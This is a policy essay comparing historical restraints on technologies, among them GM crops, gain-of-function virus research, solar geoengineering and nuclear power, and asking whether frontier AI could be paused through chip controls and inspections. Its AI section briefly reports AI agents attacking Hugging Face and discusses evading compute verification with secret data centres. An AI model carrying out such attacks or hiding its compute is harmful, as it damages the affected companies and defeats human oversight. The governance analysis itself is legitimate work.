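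The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, though it never passed a law to stop them. Each crop needed approval at European level, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. When ministers deadlocked, the European Commission could approve a crop itself, but for years it chose not to. Because new crops needed permission, a minority of governments and a reluctant Commission were enough to stop a technology that large companies badly wanted to sell.

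The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. American officials said the halt was costing maize farmers about $300 million a year in lost exports. In 2006 a panel ruled that the European Union had caused undue delay, and that six of its members had banned particular crops without a proper assessment of the risks. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the Union free to require approval.

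The ruling changed little on European farms. Since 2004 the Commission has approved dozens of GM crops for import, and European farmers feed large amounts of GM soya to their animals. But they still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved before the halt, and mostly in Spain. A 2015 law lets governments ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and nineteen countries did so for all or part of their territory within months. Much of the restraint has therefore turned into leakage, since Europeans use GM crops grown in the Americas.

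Estimates of what Europe has lost depend on how much GM crops raise yields. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated that European adoption would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would prevent deforestation elsewhere. But the US National Academies of Sciences reported in 2016 that American yields had not risen noticeably faster since farmers adopted GM crops. The benefits also vary by crop and pest, so average results for Indian cotton don't reliably predict results for French wheat.

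Other countries may have lost more. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Its government gave health as the main reason but also worried that planting the grain could harm exports to Europe.

The European Union is now relaxing its rules for gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that such plants fell under the GM law. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to treat many of them much like ordinary varieties if breeders could have produced the same changes by conventional methods. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the strict rules. The new rules would apply two years after becoming law. Opponents still object that most food from the edited plants would carry no label for shoppers.

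### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists make a virus more infectious or more harmful, hoping to learn which natural strains threaten people. Critics think an accident could start the kind of pandemic this work is meant to prevent. After a public outcry, flu researchers voluntarily paused some of their experiments in January 2012, then resumed them a year later.

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for disputed experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, although neither accident had involved such experiments. It asked privately funded scientists to stop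 voluntarily.

The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. The panel, whose members' names the government did not publish, reviewed only a few projects in its first years, largely because the NIH and other agencies decided which ones to send. The agencies funding the research could thus decide what counted as dangerous, as the NIH had during the pause. In 2016, NIH officials concluded that the pause did not cover a grant supporting work on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

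The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the question of whether to restrict gain-of-function research. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to change policy. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the White House wrote stricter rules. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for those rules. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, and some scientists complained that the agency had included work that posed no such danger.

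Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, the 2014 pause gave officials time to design a review. It was less successful because the two sides never agreed on which experiments were too dangerous. Federal funding also gave officials only partial control. Laboratories abroad could continue, and the new order still leaves most privately funded American research to a later policy.

### Solar geoengineering

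Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight into space to cool the Earth, for example by putting fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions, that the technique might disturb rainfall, and that stopping it suddenly would bring rapid warming.

Harvard scientists planned to release up to two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The first flight, over northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked the scientists to cancel it. The project's advisory committee then recommended a delay, and Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024.

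AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that this opposition is partly circular. Critics reject experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. The argument is stronger for the physical risks than for the political ones, since a small balloon flight can't show whether governments would burn more coal.

State legislatures have acted for a different reason. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances to affect the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these bills believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft, which are mostly ice, contain chemicals that someone is secretly spraying on the public.

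In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking permission or measuring the result. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". Stardust, a much more serious company with offices in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particles. It says it would deploy them only for governments.

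So far the restraint has mostly stopped university scientists who consulted the public and published their plans, but has done little to stop companies. This is close to the problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Nobody has tried to cool the planet on a scale that would matter. Doing so would require a fleet of special aircraft and probably a government's consent. Public research may be returning. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on the subject, including small outdoor experiments.

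### Why some held and others didn't

The opponents who succeeded could usually withhold something the developers needed. Congress could refuse money for the supersonic airliner, and European ministers could refuse to approve crops. Oppenheimer's committee could withhold only its approval, which Truman didn't need. The Saami Council had no legal veto over Harvard, but the university cared about its reputation and had promised to listen. Make Sunsets had made no such promise and needed very little money.

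Having a foreign rival mattered less than what people thought they would lose by falling behind. The United States faced Soviet competition over both the hydrogen bomb and the supersonic airliner. The military chiefs told Truman that a Soviet monopoly of the bomb would be "intolerable". A Soviet airliner threatened little more than American sales and pride. Europe could likewise do without GM crops because its farmers had good conventional seed and could import GM feed.

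The two longest restraints, on supersonic flight and GM crops, began to loosen once developers offered versions that avoided some of the original objections. Quieter supersonic flight resolves part of the complaint about noise, and gene-edited plants can be made without genes from another species. Lifting a restraint for this reason is better than lifting it out of fear of a rival, but only if the new version is as harmless as its developers say.

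Two of these restraints also rested on weak evidence of harm. The National Academies found no sign that GM food on the market was less safe to eat than other food, although some GM crops have encouraged weeds that resist herbicides. The state bans on geoengineering owe much to belief in chemtrails, a spraying programme that doesn't exist. Poorly supported restraints can last partly because people blame regulators for accidents but rarely for lost benefits, as happened with nuclear safety. AI Impacts noticed the same pattern in its cases. The lost benefits can be serious. More nuclear power, for example, would have prevented deaths from coal smoke. How long a restraint lasts is therefore a poor guide to whether it was wise. Truman overruled the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in three months, although they had much better reasons than the legislators who banned chemtrails.

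## What conditions let a pluralistic society restrain a technology?

Opponents of a technology did best when they could withhold something its developers needed, but people have proposed many other explanations for their success. A 2026 column in Mint credits the pause on mirror life to five conditions: scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the field was small, no government had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own research. It suggests that the pause might have failed if any condition had been missing.

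Restraint has worked elsewhere without some of the column's five conditions. European governments blocked GM crops after large companies had invested in them, and Congress gave up the supersonic airliner while the Soviet Union was building one. Ten conditions are worth testing, including most of those five, though each has at least one historical case that counts against it.

### Whose consent the developer needs

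Europe's halt on GM crops is the best evidence that requiring approval restrains a technology, because a minority of governments could maintain the halt by withholding approval. France's nuclear reactors are the clearest counterexample, since they also needed permits and the country built dozens of them.

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied anti-nuclear campaigns in 18 democracies before Chernobyl. His comparison of France with West Germany suggests that a permission rule does little unless the people applying it have grounds to refuse and enough independence to act on them. German judges could consider whether a reactor was safe enough, because a 1976 law allowed a licence only if the builder had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible. In 1977 they suspended construction of four reactors. France had no nuclear energy law, only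 regulations and decrees, so French judges mostly considered whether officials had followed the right procedure. Opponents there sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, also found a good deal of anti-nuclear litigation in both countries, and argues that its effect depended partly on how centralised the political system was.

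Restraint is also easier when a technology has few developers and their facilities are easy to see. A reactor takes years to build at a publicly known site. In early 1975 a few hundred protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Police removed them, but several thousand people returned within days, and the occupation lasted for most of the year. Maas also noticed that restraint was easier when one institution controlled a whole line of work, presumably because it could cancel the work alone. The hydrogen bomb counts against this condition. It had a single developer and needed enormous facilities, but the developer was the government, which kept its plans secret and didn't need anyone else's approval.

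Regulators' fear of being blamed for accidents also favours restraint. The clearest example comes from AI Impacts' study of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. An ethics board that approves such a trial may be blamed if a volunteer dies, but nobody holds it responsible for people who die waiting for a vaccine. The first such trial for COVID-19 began only after several vaccines had been approved.

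But American regulators faced the same incentive in the 1990s and still let GM crops onto the market. Nearly all regulators share this incentive, so it can't explain why some countries held back and others didn't.

### Alarm and expert opinion

Italy is the best evidence that warning events matter, because its two votes against nuclear power followed Chernobyl and Fukushima. But biologists paused recombinant DNA work without any accident, and France and Britain continued with nuclear power after Chernobyl. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* compares how Sweden, France and West Germany responded to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the oil embargo of 1973–74. In its theory, a shock may push an issue to the top of the agenda, but what happens next depends on factors such as public opinion and the timing of elections. A shock can also favour a technology, as when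 France announced its huge reactor programme in response to the oil crisis.

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a theory of what prepares a country to react to an accident. They set it out in a 1991 article and in their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), with nuclear power as a main example. It uses two concepts. A policy image is the way people understand an issue, and a venue is a body with authority to decide it. Their account of nuclear power runs roughly as follows:

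1. In the 1950s most people saw nuclear power as clean, modern and cheap, and left it to a small group of officials, utilities and members of Congress who all supported it.
2. From the mid-1960s, press coverage grew steadily more negative as critics publicised doubts about safety.
3. The doubts gave other bodies a reason to get involved, including courts, state governments and rival committees of Congress, which had less interest in protecting the industry.
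4. Lawsuits and hearings in these new venues produced more bad news, which damaged the image further and attracted still more critics.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry had lost its good image and its control over decisions, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors. French opponents of nuclear power also had frightening arguments, but they had few other venues in which to make them.

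Scientists have the most influence while a technology still depends on their own experiments. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA is the best example of restraint through agreement among leading scientists, since those who called for the halt would also have done the work. Scientists can also end such restraint. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists avoided research on solar geoengineering for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

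The hydrogen bomb is again the strongest counterexample to the idea that scientists' opposition is enough to stop a technology, because Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee, which had advised against developing it. Nor is their opposition necessary, since European governments restricted GM crops even though most scientists thought the approved ones were safe to eat. Kolb cites research on nuclear power that found serious disagreement among scientists in every country it examined, regardless of what happened to its reactors. How much politicians disagreed varied between countries, and this did affect the outcome.

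### Profits, rivals and security

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. In his terms, the early promotion of nuclear power was client politics, because a few companies gained a lot and each taxpayer lost a little. Restraint usually makes many people slightly safer while a few companies lose heavily, so the companies have much more reason to organise than the public does.

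Wilson called this second pattern entrepreneurial politics, because an energetic person or group has to mobilise a public that wouldn't organise itself. William Shurcliff did this in his campaign against sonic booms. Wilson's scheme explains why restraint is hard to win, but it does not show that the side with more at stake always wins.

Companies have less reason to fight for a technology if they can't collect the benefits. Solar geoengineering is the best example. AI Impacts puts its cost at $1–10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of its possible benefit, but no company could charge everyone who benefited from the cooling. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since people who could not have profited from a technology had little temptation to resist. GM crops show that a profitable technology can be stopped too, since seed companies could charge farmers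 for them but still lost in Europe.

Restraint is easier when a good substitute exists. Ordinary jets already flew the supersonic airliner's routes. CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also had substitutes. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in the late 1970s, and in the 1980s DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. But Truman approved the hydrogen bomb even though the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

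The evidence on energy dependence is mixed. Kolb found no clear link between a country's dependence on imported energy in 1973 and the share of its planned reactors that it gave up. But Brutschin and colleagues found that dependence on imported fuel made countries more likely to build a first reactor.

Sometimes a competing industry joins a technology's opponents. The best evidence is the money that American fossil-fuel companies gave to politicians after Chernobyl. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, considered a related argument while comparing anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. The argument was that France protected nuclear power because it had no strong energy companies, while the United States could leave its powerful ones to defend their own interests. Kitschelt objected that West Germany and Sweden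 also had weak energy industries, yet both retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

The belief that national security depends on a technology is probably the hardest obstacle to restraint, as the hydrogen bomb showed. But such beliefs can change. Sweden worked towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s and had most of what it needed by the end of the decade. Public opinion then turned against the bomb, the governing Social Democrats were divided over it, and critics argued that a small arsenal would cost a great deal and might draw Sweden into a war. Sweden had given up the programme by 1968.

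### Before or after the first reactor

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, since nobody can reliably predict the harm.

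The best evidence for starting early comes from four countries in Kolb's study. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had plans for nuclear power but no commercial reactors when their protest movements formed, and all four gave up their whole programmes. Among the fourteen countries that had already built reactors or were building them, only Austria abandoned its whole programme before Chernobyl. Kolb argues that governments have less to lose by changing course when they have not yet spent much.

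Holding a technology back early can also keep it unattractive. AI Impacts notes that reactors at first became cheaper each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled, as most new technologies do. After about 1970 the industry built fewer plants than it might have and tried fewer new designs, so it had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Maas's list of cases suggests another advantage of acting early, which is that developers gave up more easily when a project was far from finished, its payoff was uncertain and it had no profitable uses along the way.

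Early objections can fail. Oppenheimer's committee opposed the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build it, but the United States built it anyway. Restraint can also come late, as when Germany closed reactors that had run for decades. Acting early also means guessing at the risks. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work had no evidence that it was dangerous, and within a few years most of them thought it wasn't.

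### What protest changed

Kolb measured what the movements achieved by the share of each country's planned reactors that it shut down or never built because of opposition, up to 1986. He also scored the "openness" of each political system from 0 to 12, based on six features: the strength of parliament against the government, federalism, a second chamber, referendums, judicial review and the number of effective parties. Most of these features also indicate how many bodies can block a decision.

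| Countries | Openness score | Share of planned reactors given up |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway (no reactors yet) | 1–4 | 100% |
| Austria (one finished, never run) | 3 | 100% |
| Netherlands, Spain | 5 | 60%, 39% |
| Italy, West Germany, United States, Switzerland | 7–10 | 25–44% |
| Belgium, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Sweden | 0–4 | 0–20% |

The strength of the anti-nuclear movement did not reliably predict what share of its planned reactors a country gave up. France and West Germany had the strongest movements, but France gave up none and West Germany about a third. The Netherlands had a fairly weak movement and gave up 60%. Disagreement among politicians was the best predictor. Its correlation with the share given up was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for public opinion and an unreliable 0.34 for movement strength.

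The disagreement result is partly circular. A country got the top score for disagreement if a major party opposed nuclear construction, which is itself a step towards stopping it. Politicians may also abandon a programme because it is failing for other reasons. Kolb suspects that protest itself caused many of the splits, but he acknowledges that showing this would require following each country over time.

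The histories of individual decisions are more convincing. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls how strongly voters opposed nuclear power, and his government stopped the nuclear part of its energy plan. Protesters had already persuaded parliament to put off the decision and hold a public debate. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended an anti-nuclear festival near the site of a proposed nuclear plant in August 1978. The main opposition party withdrew its commitment to nuclear power in May 1980, and the government shelved the plant for good that month.

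In Austria, most leaders of the conservative opposition called for a "no" vote in the 1978 referendum on the country's only reactor. Kolb thinks the anti-nuclear movement would have lost without their support, which is plausible given that it won by only 30,000 votes.

Violent protests against nuclear power had very different results in France and West Germany. In July 1977, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched against a French reactor at Malville. The march ended in fighting with police, the movement never fully recovered, and the government changed nothing. In northern Germany, clashes at Brokdorf in late 1976 made nuclear power a national issue, and both governing parties began to split over it. The German authorities then issued no construction licence for a reactor between July 1977 and July 1982, because builders first had to show what they would do with the waste. German Greens could also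 make the governing parties lose elections by winning a few per cent of the vote, but French Greens could not.

Kitschelt explained such differences by how easily outsiders can get a new demand onto the government's agenda and how well the government can carry out its decisions.

| | Government carries out its decisions easily | Government has difficulty carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are heard | Sweden | United States |
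| Outsiders are mostly shut out | France | West Germany |

On this account, opponents of nuclear power in Sweden worked through the political parties and changed government policy. In France, opponents had no access to policymaking and no means of obstructing the government's plans. In the United States and West Germany, they could not make the government abandon nuclear power, but they could delay individual plants, which led to a stalemate.

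Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also says Sweden's official channels gave opponents the means to delay nuclear power, while France ignored equally widespread protest. But by Kolb's count, Sweden gave up less than 8% of its planned reactors. Swedish opponents mainly won the promise of a later phase-out.

All these figures probably overstate what protest achieved, because utilities also cancelled reactors when electricity demand slowed. Kolb, who worked for a German foundation that supports protest movements, argues that the two causes interacted, because a utility that lost several years to lawsuits had time to notice that it no longer needed the plant. He also cites a 1981 estimate in *Atomwirtschaft*, a nuclear industry magazine, that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour but would have cost 6.1 without the delays and rule changes.

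### Ten cases and ten conditions

In the table below, "yes" means a condition favourable to restraint was present. A project that depended on a legislature for money counts as needing permission. Many entries are debatable.

| Case | Needed permission | Few, visible sites | Blamed regulator | Warning event | Scientists agreed | Profit hard to capture | Substitute | Rival industry | No security stake | Early start | Result |
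|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | partly | no | Growth stopped |
| German reactors after 2011 | no | yes | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | All closed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | no | yes | no | no | yes | partly | no | no | yes | yes | Seven-month halt |
| Human reproductive cloning | partly | no | partly | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | No confirmed birth, but hardly feasible |
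| Heritable gene editing | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | no | yes | no | yes | yes | Mostly holding |
| Hydrogen bomb | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes | no | no | yes | Built |
| US supersonic airliner | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes | no | yes | partly | Cancelled |
| GM crops in Europe | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | no | yes | partly | yes | no | Hardly grown, widely imported |
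| Dangerous virus research, 2014 | partly | partly | no | yes | no | yes | partly | no | partly | no | Partial three-year pause |
| Solar geoengineering | partly | partly | no | no | partly | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | University tests stopped, start-ups continue |

The number of favourable conditions doesn't predict the outcome. The hydrogen bomb and the recombinant DNA pause each have four "yes" entries and one "partly", but they had opposite outcomes.

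The table can't isolate a cause either. Ten conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. A condition could also match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, a given condition would match the outcome in at least eight of the ten cases about 5% of the time, and there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the ten conditions matched that well.

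The cases are weak evidence about which conditions matter, because only one of them, the hydrogen bomb, is a clear failure. Any condition that happened to be missing there will look important. Many of the conditions also occur together. A young field tends to be small and to have no profits, competitors or military interest, so the recombinant DNA pause can't show which of these mattered. The cases also influenced one another, most obviously through Paul Berg, who was involved in two of them.

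The results of even a larger, more systematic comparison depend heavily on which cases it includes. Across all 18 countries in Kolb's study, having a small population correlated with giving up more reactors (0.58), while openness barely did (0.11). When he removed the four countries that had no reactors yet, the correlation for small populations fell to an unreliable 0.20 and the correlation for openness rose to 0.51.

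Four conditions still hold up fairly well, because each can explain why similar cases ended differently.

- Someone outside the project could refuse consent. Harvard gave up its geoengineering experiment after its own advisory committee listened to objectors, while Make Sunsets asked nobody and launched its balloons.
- People did not think national security was at stake. The United States faced the same rival over the airliner and the hydrogen bomb, and raced only for the bomb.
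- Nobody yet depended on the technology. Austria voted before its first reactor ran and has kept its ban, while Sweden already had reactors running and built more.
- There was an acceptable substitute. Europe had one for GM seed but not for cheap GM animal feed, and it kept importing the feed.

These pairs also differ in other ways, such as Truman deciding in secret while Congress debated the airliner in public. The other six conditions probably help in narrower circumstances. Agreement among scientists can sustain a short halt while the scientists still control the work, and a warning event often determines when a restraint begins.

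### Veto points work both ways

Systems with many veto points slow down technologies that need permission, and they also obstruct new rules on technologies already allowed. Kolb's fourteen countries with reactors built or under way fit the first pattern. The four most open systems gave up between a quarter and nearly half of their planned reactors, while most of those with few veto points gave up little or nothing. Congress fits the second pattern, since it failed to pass a law on recombinant DNA or human cloning although most members wanted some kind of rule. Britain, with fewer veto points, banned reproductive cloning within three weeks.

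Courts also block things more easily than they create them. Kolb draws on *The Hollow Hope* (1991), in which the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American judges rarely achieve social reform because they depend on elected officials to carry out their orders. That dependence mattered little to opponents of nuclear power, who only needed a judge to stop something. It matters more to people who want a new safety agency or a new law, which a court can't create.

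However, veto points mostly caused delay. The five countries that gave up nuclear power entirely before Chernobyl all scored 4 or less for openness, and in most of them a government or parliament changed its mind under pressure from voters. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had ever permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Kolb found one later exception, the German plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran only briefly before judges invalidated its construction permit.

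Delay also works only against developers, such as utilities, that need a lot of time and borrowed money. A company with a cheap product can have millions of customers before any official reviews it, and after that the veto points make the product harder to restrict.

The same conditions can protect a restraint once it is law, as they have protected the budget rider on heritable gene editing. The American ban on supersonic flight over land is easier to undo because it is an FAA regulation, which the agency can replace without a vote in Congress.

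## Does AI meet those conditions?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meets few of the conditions that helped restrain earlier technologies. An American company doesn't need a licence to train or release a new model. A 2026 presidential order addresses the risks of frontier models, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the order expressly states it does not authorise mandatory approval before release.

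The table below sets frontier AI beside three of the earlier cases. As before, "yes" means a condition favourable to restraint was present.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hydrogen bomb | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed permission | yes | no | yes | no |
| Few, visible sites | yes | yes | yes | yes for training, no for use |
| Blamed regulator | yes | no | no | no |
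| Warning event | partly | no | no | partly |
| Scientists agreed | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Profit hard to capture | partly | partly | no | no |
| Substitute | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Rival industry | yes | no | no | partly |
| No security stake | partly | yes | no | no |
| Early start | no | yes | yes | partly |

AI has fewer clear "yes" entries than any of the ten earlier cases, although the number of favourable conditions did not predict how those cases turned out. Some of the entries for AI could change quickly. No AI accident has yet had the political effect of Chernobyl, but AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a more damaging attack might have that effect. Publishers and film studios have sued AI companies, so far mostly for payment.

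### The supply of chips

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Peter Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours an international halt.

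William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. The Texas data centre covers more ground than Central Park.

Only a few companies can make such chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the sole supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues. A small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips.

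AI developers therefore need supplies that others can withhold, just as seed companies needed approval from European ministers. The suppliers' governments already license exports, and the United States has used that power to keep advanced chips from China. But such control does not lead to restraint if the government that holds it wants the technology, as Truman's government wanted the hydrogen bomb.

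### Copies, money and rivals

A finished AI model is much harder to keep out of use than the finished reactor at Shoreham, which New York State kept from ever running at full power. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Peter Barnett points out that even if a developer deleted every copy of a model, it could not prove this to a rival government.

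Open models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that he expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held. Anthropic has kept Mythos from the public because it could help hackers. Most open models come from Chinese companies, so an American law could not stop their release.

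The profits from AI go to its developers, which was not true of solar geoengineering. Customers pay the leading AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors expect much more. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that five large technology companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, and that more than 3,000 American data centres were planned or under construction. Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Many of these commitments run for years, so a company that slowed down would still have to pay.

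American nuclear power declined despite heavy investment, though, once demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. *After the AI Crash* is mainly about the danger that technology companies have overbuilt in the same way. A financial collapse could slow AI even if nobody chose to slow it.

Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, which makes AI look more like Sweden's running reactors than Austria's unused one. But nobody depends on a model that developers haven't trained yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, make this point in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but they say ChatGPT could stay. A halt to new training would deprive companies and investors of future products, while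 ordinary users would keep what they have.

National security is the hardest condition to meet. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists competition with China among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and President Trump's opposition. A country that pauses alone can be overtaken if the pause outlasts its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example, using assumed figures, in which the leader is 12 months ahead of its rival but needs 35.5 months of safety research to bring the danger below a chosen limit. The leader would have to give up either that limit or its lead.

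### Two ways AI differs from a reactor

A country that builds half as many nuclear reactors can expect about half as many accidents, and even Chernobyl left most of the world unharmed. Some researchers fear that a single AI system could do worldwide harm. If they are right, partial restraint might achieve much less for AI than for nuclear power, depending on how likely each developer is to cause such a disaster.

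Suppose ten developers are working on such systems, and each has the same independent chance of causing a worldwide disaster over some period.

| Developers who continue | Chance of disaster if each has a 10% chance | Chance of disaster if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

If a disaster would be an unlikely accident, stopping half the developers removes more than a third of the danger. But if almost any developer who continues would cause one, stopping half of them barely reduces the danger, though it may gain time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want a ban without exceptions. Historical precedents can't show which case is closer to the truth. Other harms from AI, such as fraud, grow with use, and partial restraint can reduce them,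 as it did with reactors.

Reactors are also easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a model can look the same from outside as one running models for customers, and today's chips can do both jobs. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for electricity and bombs, so inspectors can watch the uranium and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that AI chips allow no such separation, because controlling them closely means watching what all their users do. The author, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip exports, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

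Fithian thinks the size of a frontier training run makes up for much of this, because an evader would have to keep a huge number of chips busy for months while pretending to use them for something else. This is a good argument for chips that inspectors know about. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors learn nothing about secret data centres by checking declared chips, and that running a model to do AI research takes relatively few chips.

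### Would a lasting halt need a police state?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied nuclear power for AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that ordinary regulation could stall AI, as it had stalled American reactors, while the rest of society carried on. He wrote that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. He also expected algorithms to improve more slowly once money and talent left the field. Most of his examples of worldwide pauses had lasted about fifty years, so he thought they were useful evidence about a pause of a century but not one of a thousand years.

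Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than Heninger suggests, because slower growth in electricity demand caused much of the slowdown and every plant needed a licence. France and South Korea also kept building reactors without making Americans less safe, but a halt to AI that left two countries building frontier models would be little use if either could cause a worldwide disaster.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is not the author of *The Closing Window*, took the opposite view in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). His argument went roughly as follows:

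1. A country that broke a worldwide pause might become immensely rich, so there would always be a temptation to defect. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens for the same reason.
2. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban raised that price by 1,000%, hardware progress could bring it back down within about a decade.
3. Algorithms improve too, often through small experiments and freely published ideas. To stop this, governments would have to monitor what most people regard as free speech.
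4. A pause of more than a few decades would therefore plausibly require a global police state.

Better algorithms make the problem in the second step much worse. Barnett cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition had halved about every nine months. If algorithms for general-purpose AI improved at that rate while hardware kept its historical pace, the two together would take about two years to cancel a 1,000% price rise.

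He acknowledged that his conclusion was uncertain, and gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, shared his fear that the institutions enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny. She also doubted that governments would agree to one, and expected that a pause in only some countries would drive the least cautious researchers to the others.

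The comparison with tax havens doesn't fit AI today. A small country can cut its taxes on its own, but to train a frontier model it needs a vast number of chips from suppliers that other governments control. The comparison will fit much better if training becomes cheap.

Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Semafor describes it as a temporary joint pause by the United States and China on frontier research. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which inconvenience factories, pharmacists and doctors but have not created a dictatorship. Ordinary computers would stay largely outside the system, because training one frontier model would take an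 estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together.

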